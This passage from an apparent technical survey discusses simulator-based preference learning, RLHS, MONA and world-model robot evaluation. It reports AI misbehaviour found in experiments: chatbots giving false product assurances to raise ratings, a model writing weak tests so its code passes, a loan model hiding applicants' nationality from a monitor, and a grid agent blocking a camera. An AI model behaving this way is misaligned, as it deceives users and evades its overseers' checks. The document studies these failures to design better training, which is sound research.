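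The loss from not using the best policy is therefore at most the amount by which the pessimistic score underrates that policy. This bound no longer depends on how much the unpenalised simulation overrates other policies, which is the usual source of the optimizer's curse.

Their Theorem 6.1 splits this amount into two terms. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ H × R_max × C × √(a / N_o) + 2κ × √(b / N_p)

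The first term is the *transition term*. A transition is one step from a situation and an action to the next situation, and N_o is the number of transitions in the recordings. H is the number of steps in a rollout, R_max is the highest possible total reward, and C is the concentrability coefficient, which is large when the recordings cover the best policy poorly. In the second term, the *reward term*, N_p is the number of comparisons, and κ depends on the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. The quantities a and b change slowly with the amount of data and grow with the complexity of the models and the confidence required.

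The transition term does not depend on N_p, the number of comparisons, so only more or better recordings can reduce it. It corresponds to simulator error, since it compares the same policy under the same rewards but different dynamics. The reward term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_p. It reflects the difficulty of inferring a person's values from a limited number of answers, not judgment error, because the theorem assumes that her answers come from her true values. If she consistently misjudged what she saw, her mistakes would add to the loss, and more answers of the same kind would not remove them.

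The factor κ reflects how hard it is to measure large differences in total reward. When nearly everyone prefers the same rollout, each answer provides little information about how much better that rollout is. If total rewards can differ by at most 1 point, κ is about 5, and if they can differ by 5 points, it is about 150. In the second case, the guarantee requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

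With recorded pairs, the reward term has an extra multiplier that can be very large if the recordings rarely show behaviour like the best policy's. Simulated pairs remove this multiplier because the program can generate the behaviour that needs evaluating. But the program still needs good recordings to simulate that behaviour correctly.

The number of comparisons needed to reach a target is roughly proportional to

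1 / (target gap − simulator gap)²

Both gaps are losses relative to the best possible policy. The target gap is the loss the engineers will accept, and the simulator gap is the loss that would remain if they knew the true rewards but had to plan with the learned dynamics. Suppose they accept a loss of 20 points on a 100-point scale. With simulator gaps of 0, 10 and 15, the formula gives 1/400, 1/100 and 1/25, so the comparisons needed are in the ratio 1:4:16. If a perfect simulator required 50 comparisons, the others would require 200 and 800. A simulator gap of 19 would require 20,000, and at 20 the guarantee fails however many comparisons people make.

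More recorded transitions can therefore save a lot of human effort. According to the theorem, the simulator gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_o, so reducing it from 15 to 10 would take 2.25 times as many transitions. That reduction would eliminate three-quarters of the comparisons.

Errors in the dynamics and the rewards can cancel out, so the loss can be smaller than the simulator gap. Pace and colleagues give an example with two actions, one of which leads to a good outcome 80% of the time and the other 40%. The world model puts both at 50%, with a margin of error of 40 percentage points for the better action and 10 for the worse one. A pessimistic planner given the true rewards scores the actions at 10% and 40% and picks the worse one. If the rewards are also completely uncertain, the planner scores both at zero and may pick the better one by chance. Nobody could rely on this, but it means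 a good result does not prove the simulator was accurate.

### The sepsis experiment

Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy. The recorded pairs in the table are those on which OPRL's reward models disagreed most. The last column is for a method that can try policies in the true environment.

| Task | Recorded pairs (OPRL) | Simulated pairs (Sim-OPRL) | Pairs from the true environment |
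|---|---|---|---|
| Five-situation example | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In the sepsis task, a policy decides at each of 20 steps whether to give a simulated patient antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and ventilation. The patient can be in any of 1,440 conditions, which combine vital signs, blood glucose and diabetes status. The patient dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal. The policy earns 1 point for survival and loses 1 for death. Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many comparisons as OPRL, but three times as many as the method with access to the true environment. The latter also keeps improving its world model, which an offline method can't do. The exact figures may be imprecise because the sepsis comparisons came in batches of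 100, and the lowest average is smaller than one batch.

The recordings were also unusually helpful. They covered 10,000 simulated patients treated by a nearly optimal policy with 10% noise, and real hospital records may be much further from the best treatment. In tests with the running robot, simulated questions did not compensate for poor recordings. With 30 comparisons and recordings of random movements, Sim-OPRL scored 49 out of 100 and OPRL 47, a difference well within the margin of error. With recordings that included expert movements, they scored 80 and 72.

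Pace and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the five-situation example. Performance fell when they removed pessimism about the dynamics from the final policy. It also fell when they removed it only from the rollouts used for questions, because people's answers would then be wasted on behaviour the simulator can't predict. Choosing pairs without regard to the reward models' disagreement also lowered performance. With fewer recordings, the method needed many more comparisons, as the theorem predicts. Nearly optimal recordings worked best, but perfectly optimal ones were worse because they all showed the same sequence of actions.

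### Where the guarantee can fail

The theorem assumes that the world model could learn the true dynamics. In the sepsis simulator, a drug that raises blood pressure returns low pressure to normal 70% of the time in patients without diabetes. In diabetic patients, it does so only 50% of the time and overshoots to high pressure another 40%. The experiment's records included diabetes status, but if they had omitted it, every world model would have learned an average response that was wrong for both groups. More records would not have fixed this, and the five models would have made similar predictions, so the pessimism penalty would not have reflected the error.

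Even when the assumption holds, the proof no longer applies if the penalties are too small, because the pessimistic score can then exceed the real value. The theory gives penalty sizes that nobody can calculate in practice, so Pace and colleagues set them by hand.

The theorem also assumes that people score a simulated situation as they would a real one. The experiments could not test this, because the preference labels came from each task's true reward function rather than from people, such as doctors comparing patients. The results therefore measure the effects of simulator error and limited data when judgment error is zero.

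Kazantzidis and colleagues object that a reward function written for the real environment does not apply to imagined images. The objection is weaker in the sepsis task, where every simulated condition is a valid combination of readings that the function can score. But a real doctor would see the treatment as well as the result, and might not judge the rollout by survival alone.

The Bradley-Terry formula in Sim-OPRL adds up the rewards in a rollout, while people often seem to judge the decisions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* shows that adding up rewards and judging decisions predict the same preferences if two rollouts start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. But chance affects how sepsis patients respond to treatment, so a doctor may prefer sound treatment of a patient who died to reckless treatment of one who survived. Sim-OPRL would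 count that preference as evidence that death is the better outcome.

A doctor's expectations about what happens next can also influence her choice. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as choosing between clips by adding the rewards they see to the value they expect after the clip ends. A patient who is alive but deteriorating at step 20 earns the same point as one who is recovering, but a doctor is unlikely to see them as equal. She would base her forecast on real patients, not on the simulator.

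Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a model of how people judge decisions that assumes the person knows the dynamics. When the simulator is wrong, the person could have either the simulator's dynamics or the real ones in mind. Suppose a doctor is evaluating a rollout in which a simulated patient recovers after receiving a drug she knows to be harmful. She may prefer this rollout because the patient recovered, or reject it because the treatment was dangerous. Both answers are reasonable, but if she rejects it, the label used to train the reward model doesn't show whether she objected to the outcome or didn't believe it.

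### Asking which rollout is realistic

Bhamidipaty and colleagues avoid this confusion by asking which rollout is more realistic, rather than which is better at the task. In the hypothetical maze example from earlier, a person may honestly prefer the shortcut through the wall when judging task performance, but reject it when judging realism.

The harm from preferring the shortcut depends on what the reward model learns from that preference. If it learns only that arriving early is good, it will still be right in a corrected simulator, but if it learns that walking into that particular wall is good, it will mislead the agent even there. Sim-OPRL's reward models score actions as well as situations, so they could learn either. In both cases the world model still wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through the wall, because Sim-OPRL never uses people's answers to correct the dynamics.

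Bhamidipaty and colleagues use answers about realism to train the world model itself. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace a rollout's total reward with the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives it:

ℓ(τ) = log p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + log p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + …

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive situations, a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions, and p is the world model's probability for each transition. For a single step, the predicted probability that a person will find outcome A more realistic than outcome B is p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]. Suppose the agent walks into a wall, and the model assigns a 60% chance to passing through and a 20% chance to staying put. The predicted probability that a person will find passing through more realistic is then 75%. When people choose staying put instead, training raises its probability relative to passing through.

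RENEW is a version of this method that focuses its questions on the transitions where the world model's predictions are most uncertain. It trains three copies of the model and starts most questions in situations where their predictions differ. After each round of answers, it retrains the copies and measures the differences again. In the experiments, each question covered only one step, so errors couldn't build up over a long rollout and make it hard to judge.

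### What realism questions cost and what they miss

Learning dynamics from comparisons alone takes a very large number of labels, because each label shows only which of two guesses is closer, while an observed transition shows exactly what happened. On four small puzzle games, world models trained from scratch needed about 1 million preference labels to match models trained on 1,000 observed transitions. The preference-trained models ended up much more accurate on one sliding-tile puzzle, but the difference was small on the other games. At three seconds per answer, a million labels would take a person more than 800 hours.

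Repairing an existing world model takes far fewer labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained models of mazes on 500 transitions per copy, then added 1,600 preference labels. In 10 by 10 mazes, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while questions about randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. Each selection of the most realistic of four candidates counted as three labels, so the 1,600 labels took about 530 selections.

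Choosing questions well can also keep new labels from harming the model. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, 100,000 labels from random questions made the original model worse, while the same number from RENEW improved it. But this advantage depends on the copies disagreeing where they are wrong. In two tasks with continuous motion, random questions worked better than RENEW's when each question offered two candidates.

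All the labels in these experiments, including the repairs, came from a synthetic oracle that preferred whichever candidate was closer to the true next situation. A person looking at an imagined rollout doesn't have that true situation for comparison. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect people to do well on obvious errors, such as objects passing through walls, because even infants expect solid objects to stay solid. They do not expect people to correct subtle errors in physics. A ward manager would probably notice a simulated robot driving through a closed door, but not that the simulated floor has slightly too much grip.

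The experiments also did not test whether an agent that plans in a repaired model does better in reality. They measured only prediction errors and disagreement between copies of the model. If a 97.2% accurate model made its errors at random, it would predict all ten steps of a route correctly about 75% of the time, up from 27% before the repair. A planner that searches for shortcuts could do worse, because it may seek out the errors that remain. Restricting the choice to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that for nearly any finite list, there are imperfect reward functions that never reverse the order of two policies, but the same conditions do not guarantee that such imperfect world models exist.

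The formula also causes a problem when realism questions involve rare accidents. Suppose a real robot slips on a wet floor once in 50 deliveries. A sensible person comparing a slip with a normal delivery will always say that the normal delivery is more realistic, so training pushes the probability of a slip towards zero. To teach the model the correct rate, she would have to choose the slip in one comparison out of 50. If she says that both are equally realistic, RENEW leaves her answer out by default, and counting it as a tie would teach the model that slips are as common as normal deliveries. Her answers can help remove events that never happen, but real observations are needed to learn how often other events occur.

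## Rating advice after a simulated outcome: RLHS

In the methods described so far, a person watches an agent act. A chatbot that gives advice talks to the person who rates it, so it can change what she expects to happen. If she gives a foresight rating as soon as the conversation ends, she has little to go on except those expectations, and a chatbot trained on such ratings may learn to raise her hopes. In *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating what happens to her next and then asking for her rating.

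### How a chatbot can inflate its rating

Companies commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The chatbot learns to give answers that score highly on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. Liang and colleagues argue that this can go badly wrong for advice, because the value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets has it, when none of them does. If the chatbot tells her that the cheapest one does, she is pleased, gives the chatbot the top rating and buys a television that doesn't meet her needs. If it tells her the truth, she leaves disappointed but keeps her money.

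To put this formally, let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, including her beliefs about the televisions. Let s be the state of the world, including what the televisions can really do. EU(s, z) is the total reward she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on z. Then

foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states *she* thinks possible, weighted by her beliefs

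expected hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states *the world model* predicts, weighted by its probabilities

The hindsight value of a single rollout is the total reward in it, with later rewards counting for less.

Her state of mind affects both values by determining what she buys, and it also affects the foresight value by determining what she thinks she is buying. Suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to her and an unsuitable one −1, and the conversation has left her 95% sure that the cheapest set is suitable. Its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model gives the set only a 10% chance of being suitable, its expected hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making her more confident, but it can raise the hindsight value only by steering her to a different purchase.

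### Training in a simulated shop

No people took part in the training. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, and the chatbots were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A program made up the products. Each had a price and eight features, and its listing gave each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could read the listings, while the customer saw only three options, sometimes with prices. A round of training data came about as follows:

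1. The customer receives a requirement, such as 8K resolution. In some scenarios she also wants the lowest price.
2. She talks to the chatbots of two shops that stock three options each.
3. After each conversation she buys one of the options or nothing.
4. She learns whether her purchase meets the requirement.
5. She says which shop served her better.

With immediate feedback, the customer compares the shops without step 4. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot and trained on 10,000 of them in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) fits a reward model to the comparisons, then adjusts the chatbot by trial and error to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

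They then tested the chatbots on 1,200 new scenarios and compared the customer's satisfaction with her *true utility*. A purchase without the required feature counts as −1, and buying nothing counts as 0. A purchase with the feature counts as 1 if price doesn't matter. If it does, the purchase counts as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. Satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5 are rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

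| Customer's feedback during training | Satisfaction, PPO | True utility, PPO | Satisfaction, DPO | True utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| After learning about her purchase | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| After learning about all the options | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A satisfaction of 0.97 is almost five out of five, but the true utility was −0.71. Since no purchase can count for less than −1, at least 71% of these customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With hindsight, the utility rose to 0.18, which is only modestly better than the 0 a chatbot would score if no customer bought anything. Even perfect advice would have scored below 1, because some scenarios had no suitable option.

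A customer who learns only about her own purchase can still be misled about the other options. In one test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot told her that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She bought the $950 one, and her utility was still 770/950 = 0.81. Learning that her dishwasher had adjustable racks would not have shown her that she had overpaid. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure case, and such failures may be one reason utility was slightly higher when the customer learned about every option.

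A separate study tested how well a language model stands in for a customer by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios from the training set. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a model with only a 75% chance of matching the majority in each scenario would still match it in all ten about once in 18 tries.

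### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online to use the finished chatbots, and assigned each person one of ten scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and ten used one trained with DPO using simulated hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and read answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

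| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users of the two chatbots were almost equally satisfied until they found out what they had bought. Their immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for the chatbot trained on simulated hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Liang and colleagues also report a hallucination rate across the ten scenarios of 80% with immediate feedback and 0% with simulated hindsight.

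This is good evidence that a chatbot trained on simulated outcomes can give real people better advice, at least about products in a made-up shop. But the outcomes people saw before giving their ratings were all true, so the study could not show whether people's ratings of wrong simulations are useful for training. It also sampled far more people than conversations, because the answers came from only ten scenarios.

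Liang and colleagues later tested whether the effects spread beyond shopping. They added simulated advice about restaurants and online courses, then ran the shop chatbots on general tests of truthfulness. On TrustLLM, a collection of such tests, average accuracy on tasks about false or invented statements was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. On question answering in HaluEval, another test, the corresponding scores were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58. In the version published in July 2026, they still conclude that the benefit extends to other domains. These tests measure the chatbot's honesty after training and don't vary the simulator's accuracy.

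### The independence argument

Liang and colleagues claim that simulated hindsight helps even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. They reason that although the world model may be wrong, its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate them. If the world model is itself a language model, engineers can keep it independent of the chatbot's claims by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Otherwise, if the chatbot assures the customer that a television plays 3D films, the world model might write a scene in which the customer happily watches one.

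The argument works well for random mistakes. Suppose the simulator reports the wrong result for 20% of purchases, whatever the customer buys. A suitable television then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average instead of 1, and an unsuitable one scores −0.6 instead of −1. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.2, so the chatbot may need more training data, but good advice still scores higher as long as the simulator is wrong less than half the time.

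The theorem in the paper does not cover such mistakes at all. It concerns a customer who sees N steps of an outcome and then compares two rollouts, A and B, according to the Bradley-Terry model. Her probability of preferring A lies between the values that the model gives when the difference in total reward is

R(A) − R(B) ± γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here a reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step into the future, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the uncertain part is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight and 0.05 with fifty.

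The uncertain part bounds the rewards that arrive after the customer stops watching. It shrinks as she watches for longer, even if the simulator is wrong, so an inaccurate simulation satisfies the bound as well as an accurate one of the same length. Lengthening a simulation can even make things worse because, under the simulation lemma, errors can accumulate with every step. In the shop, the horizon hardly matters, because the customer learns almost everything she needs to know as soon as she opens the box.

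The experiment most relevant to the claim replaced the large world model with Llama-2-7B, the same model as the chatbot in training. Under PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 while satisfaction rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Utility was still far above the −0.71 that immediate feedback produced, so a less accurate simulator preserved most of the benefit. The drop of 0.06 may partly be chance, given reported margins of 0.025 and 0.041. But the gap between satisfaction and utility also widened, from 0.23 to 0.37, as one would expect if some of the simulator's mistakes made the chatbot's advice look better than it was.

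### Where the outcomes came from

It is unclear how wrong any of these simulators were. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues write that the system gives the customer "ground truth information about the outcome" after she decides. In the later version, they write that a world model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulates the outcome. Both versions report the same results, including 0.41 and 0.18 under PPO. The appendices include the prompts for the customer's purchase, her comparison of the shops and her satisfaction rating, but no prompt for generating an outcome.

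The simulated outcomes most likely came straight from the shop's listings or from a language model given those listings. A program chose each product's features, so general knowledge could not reveal whether a particular invented television had 8K resolution. A world model without the listing could only have produced guesses, and guesses unrelated to the listing would hardly have taught the chatbot to describe it truthfully. If the outcomes did come from the listings, any mistakes would have been mostly misreadings, which are a mild form of simulator error. There is no such listing for the outcome of a medical treatment or an investment.

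Even in the shop, the listing does not determine the outcome when a feature is unspecified. In the conversations they print, Liang and colleagues count a chatbot's statement as false if it tells a customer that an unspecified feature is present. If the simulated outcomes followed the same rule, the simulator was pessimistic when it lacked information. That would have protected the results from the kind of error that the independence argument overlooks.

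### A simulator that rewards bad advice

One of those conversations includes three televisions, and the customer wants the cheapest one that can play 3D films. Set A costs $1,807 and set B costs $1,475, and both can play them. Set C costs $953, and its listing leaves 3D unspecified. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of sets with 3D unspecified can play 3D films, but in the world model all of them can.

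An honest chatbot tells the customer that it doesn't know about C, and she buys B. A dishonest one assures her that C plays 3D films, and she buys C. Using the definition of utility above, their advice scores as follows:

| | In the simulator | In reality, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice, she buys B | 953/1,475 = 0.65 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.89 |
| False assurance, she buys C | 1 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.40 |

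In the simulation, the customer who bought B learns that she overpaid, while the customer who bought C enjoys her film. (This assumes she learns about all the options. If she learned only about her own purchase, she would still favour C for its price.) Her hindsight rating is sensible given what she saw, so there is no judgment error. But training on that rating teaches the chatbot to give the false assurance, which is the better advice only if more than about 85% of the unspecified sets can play 3D films.

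The world model in this example was not given the conversation, so its errors are independent of what the chatbot said, as the argument requires. But they depend on what the customer buys, which the chatbot influences. The chatbot can therefore exploit the errors without causing them, by steering customers towards products that the world model already overrates. This is model exploitation, and like the optimizer's curse, it gets worse when there are more options to steer between.

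Simulated hindsight would still help here. Under immediate feedback, the chatbot gains from claiming that any television has any feature. With the faulty simulator, it gains only from claims about unspecified features, because a lie about a feature listed as absent leads to a bad simulated outcome. But the remaining lies are harder to catch because the simulator confirms them. If the chatbot and the world model are the same language model, they may well share the false assumption, in which case comparing them would not reveal it.

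A pessimistic simulator that assumed unspecified features were absent would give C a score of −1 and B a score of 1. The chatbot would then recommend B and achieve an average real utility of 0.89, compared with 1 if it knew the truth about every set. The customer loses a little when C would have been suitable, but that is worth it to avoid a 70% chance of getting the wrong television.

Independence is also harder to arrange outside a shop. In the shop, the customer takes one of four actions, so engineers can tell the world model which one without showing it the conversation. If someone follows a chatbot's business plan, the action consists largely of the chatbot's own words. The world model has to read the plan to predict its results, so persuasive wording may influence the prediction. The same problem arises when an agent previews the effects of its own actions.

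### MONA, the opposite design

RLHS replaces a person's forecast with a simulated outcome because the AI can corrupt the forecast. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry that the AI can corrupt the outcome, and they replace outcomes with forecasts. Their method's full name is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains an agent to choose each action by its immediate score alone:

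ordinary reinforcement learning maximises: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA maximises: reward now + an overseer's approval now

The approval is a foresight rating, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The agent can therefore still learn to carry out long plans, provided the overseer understands how each step helps. She may take as long as she likes and consult prediction markets or commission research, but she should not base her approval on what happened after the agent acted.

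MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. In one experiment, a language model earned points first for writing valid, correct tests for a program, and then for writing code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. It scored high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held out. With MONA and the same rewards, the model scored lower but wrote better code, because it got no credit at the test-writing step for the points that easy tests made available a step later.

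Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version of this result using a diagram of causal influences. When a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but not later situations or rewards. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether the action is a good idea, which is the problem RLHS tries to solve. They acknowledge that MONA cannot prevent undesired behaviour that pays off in a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear, and a false assurance about a television is behaviour of this kind.

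### When simulated outcomes become the score

Farquhar and colleagues regard RLHS as a remedy for a single-step problem that risks creating multi-step ones, and they point to an experiment with loan applications. A language model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time.

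Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality without the monitor detecting it. When two applications differed only in whether the teacher applying was Welsh or English, the model described the same finances in gloomier terms for the English teacher and then rejected her. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without using it.

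The researchers then changed how they calculated approval. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of a decision-making model and used its decision as the approval for the rewriting. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, because the decision-maker never changed. But it still learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to that tone. Reward hacking had returned even though the agent was optimising only one step.

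Like the simulated customer in RLHS, the frozen decision-maker reads the AI's text and acts on it, and the AI's score depends on what it does. But in the loan experiment the fault was in the score, which counted discrimination as correct. The simulator wasn't inaccurate, because the frozen model's decisions were real decisions. Nobody looked at the outcomes and rated them either, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a person shown the decisions would have noticed the pattern. It does show that an AI can learn to steer a fixed simulated reader towards whatever the score overrates. In the television example this was a set with unspecified features, and in the loan experiment it was a decision based on nationality.

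MONA's own evidence is also limited. Language models and formulas supplied the approval in its experiments, so the experiments did not measure how well people foresee the results of an AI's actions. The approval in the loan experiment also contributed very little. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same.

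The researchers could vary the quality of foresight only in a simple grid game. An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. An agent that looked only one step ahead never learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but it cheated again if it looked too far ahead. Even with heavy noise, some intermediate amount of foresight gave good results without cheating.

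MONA's drawback is that an agent won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so it makes sense to trust the outcome over the experts. But when the outcome score may be wrong, a surprising plan with a high score could be either brilliant or exploiting a mistake. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and proposed it for much more capable ones.

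The choice between the designs depends partly on whether the overseer's forecast or the outcome she would see is easier to corrupt. A customer who can't read the listings is easy to mislead, so hindsight helps her a lot. An overseer who can read them doesn't need to see the outcome to reject the claim that C plays 3D films. But if she too assumes that sets usually play 3D films when their listings don't mention it, she will approve the false assurance under MONA, just as the faulty simulator rewards it under RLHS.

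Customers' returns would soon show that the assumption was wrong. Engineers using RLHS could then correct the simulator, but in MONA, basing approval on returns from the chatbot's own sales would bring real outcomes back into its reward, which the method is meant to avoid. The shop could get the same information without that risk by unboxing one television of each model and trying to play a 3D film on it.

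## Grading robots in generated video

Robot developers can check a simulator by running the same policy in it and on a real robot. Several groups have done this with *video world models*, which generate camera footage. Rahtz and colleagues thought their world model was too incoherent to judge a finished agent by, but newer models can generate clear footage of a whole task.

Testing robots in generated video could save a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human labour for 2,500 real rollouts. Real rollouts also can't be repeated exactly, because nobody can put a physical scene back just as it was.

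### How the test works

1. Evaluators give the world model a picture of the starting scene, often from several cameras. The policy gets the same picture and an instruction, such as "pick up red cube, put in green bowl".
2. The policy chooses a short series of movements.
3. The world model generates the frames that it predicts will follow.
4. The policy receives those frames as if they came from the robot's cameras and chooses its next movements.
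5. When the task or the time is over, a judge watches the clip and records whether the robot succeeded or how far it got.

The judge may be a person or a program. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used a vision-language model, an AI system that can answer questions about images.

Engineers call this a *closed loop* because each generated frame affects the policy's next movement. If the model draws a cup two centimetres too far left, the policy reaches too far left, and the model must then predict the result of a movement the real robot would not have made. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that small errors can accumulate this way until control breaks down.

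The person grading the clip only has to see whether the cube ended up in the bowl, so she will rarely be wrong if the clip is clear. How much we can learn about the real robot from the clip depends almost entirely on the simulator.

### Runway's test of eight policies

Runway, a video-generation company, tested its world model, GWM-Robotics, in February 2026. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used eight policies from RoboArena, a benchmark of real robot tests. All eight controlled the same type of robot arm on tabletop tasks. The team simulated 1,450 rollouts from the starting conditions of earlier real tests. About ten people rated the robot's progress in each clip, producing more than 16,000 ratings.

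Each policy's average simulated score closely followed its real score, with a *Pearson correlation* of 0.95. This measure is 1 when the points on a graph form a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The best and worst policies were the same in simulation as in reality, with only minor reversals in the order of the other six.

The number of ratings makes this result look more certain than it is. Extra ratings make each policy's score more precise, but the correlation still rests on eight points. The standard way to calculate its uncertainty, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts the correlation r to a scale on which the error is roughly bell-shaped:

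z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ × ln(1.95 / 0.05) = 1.83

With eight policies, the standard error of z is 1/√(8 − 3) = 0.447. A 95% interval for z runs from 1.83 − 1.96 × 0.447 = 0.96 to 1.83 + 1.96 × 0.447 = 2.71. Converting back to correlations gives an interval from about 0.74 to 0.99.

Even that interval assumes that the eight policies are a random sample of those a developer might want to compare. One very good policy and one very bad one can be enough to produce a high correlation, but developers often have to choose between two versions of similar quality.

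Chen and colleagues also report a *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) of 0.033. A policy's rank violation is the largest difference between its real score and that of any policy the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or zero if there is none. The MMRV is the average of these violations. Chen and colleagues take 0.033 to mean that the worst error between any two policies is negligible, but the largest violation can be greater than the average. The eight violations add up to 8 × 0.033 = 0.264, and a reversed pair contributes to the violations of both its policies. Two policies whose real scores differ by as much as 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1, could therefore be in the wrong order.

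Runway compared its results with those of PolaRiS, which reconstructs real scenes in 3D. On the policies that both had tested, Runway's correlation was 0.986 and PolaRiS's was 0.98, and both ranked the policies correctly. A difference of 0.006 on fewer than eight policies doesn't show which method is better. Someone using PolaRiS has to scan each scene, reconstruct it and set up the objects, while GWM-Robotics needs only starting images. That makes it easy to test a robot in a new kitchen, but also to request predictions about objects that the model's training data barely covers.

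### What a correct ranking leaves open

Chen and colleagues claim only that their simulator ranks policies, and they say that they are still working on predicting absolute success rates. In this invented example, as with the delivery plans earlier, the order is right but the values are not:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Harsh simulator | 45% | 35% | 25% |
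| Generous simulator | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Both simulators have a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0. But if a hospital requires a success rate of at least 80%, all three policies fail in the harsh simulator and pass in the generous one, even though only A should pass.

A correct success rate doesn't guarantee agreement on single rollouts either. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of starting scenes both in the simulator and in reality, but the simulated failures are statistically independent of the real ones. The two outcomes agree in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of scenes. The real robot would succeed in four out of five of the scenes where the simulated one failed, so an engineer who studied those failures to find out where the robot has trouble would waste most of her time.

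### Google DeepMind's Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared absolute rates as well as rankings. The researchers fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data, used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

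In the main comparison, the robot had five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. Variations in the scene and the wording, including typos and instructions in Spanish, gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated rollout lasted eight seconds, and human evaluators scored it as a success or a failure. The predicted success rates ranked the policies accurately and correlated strongly with the real ones, but they were lower, so a developer who relied on the predicted values would have underestimated the robot.

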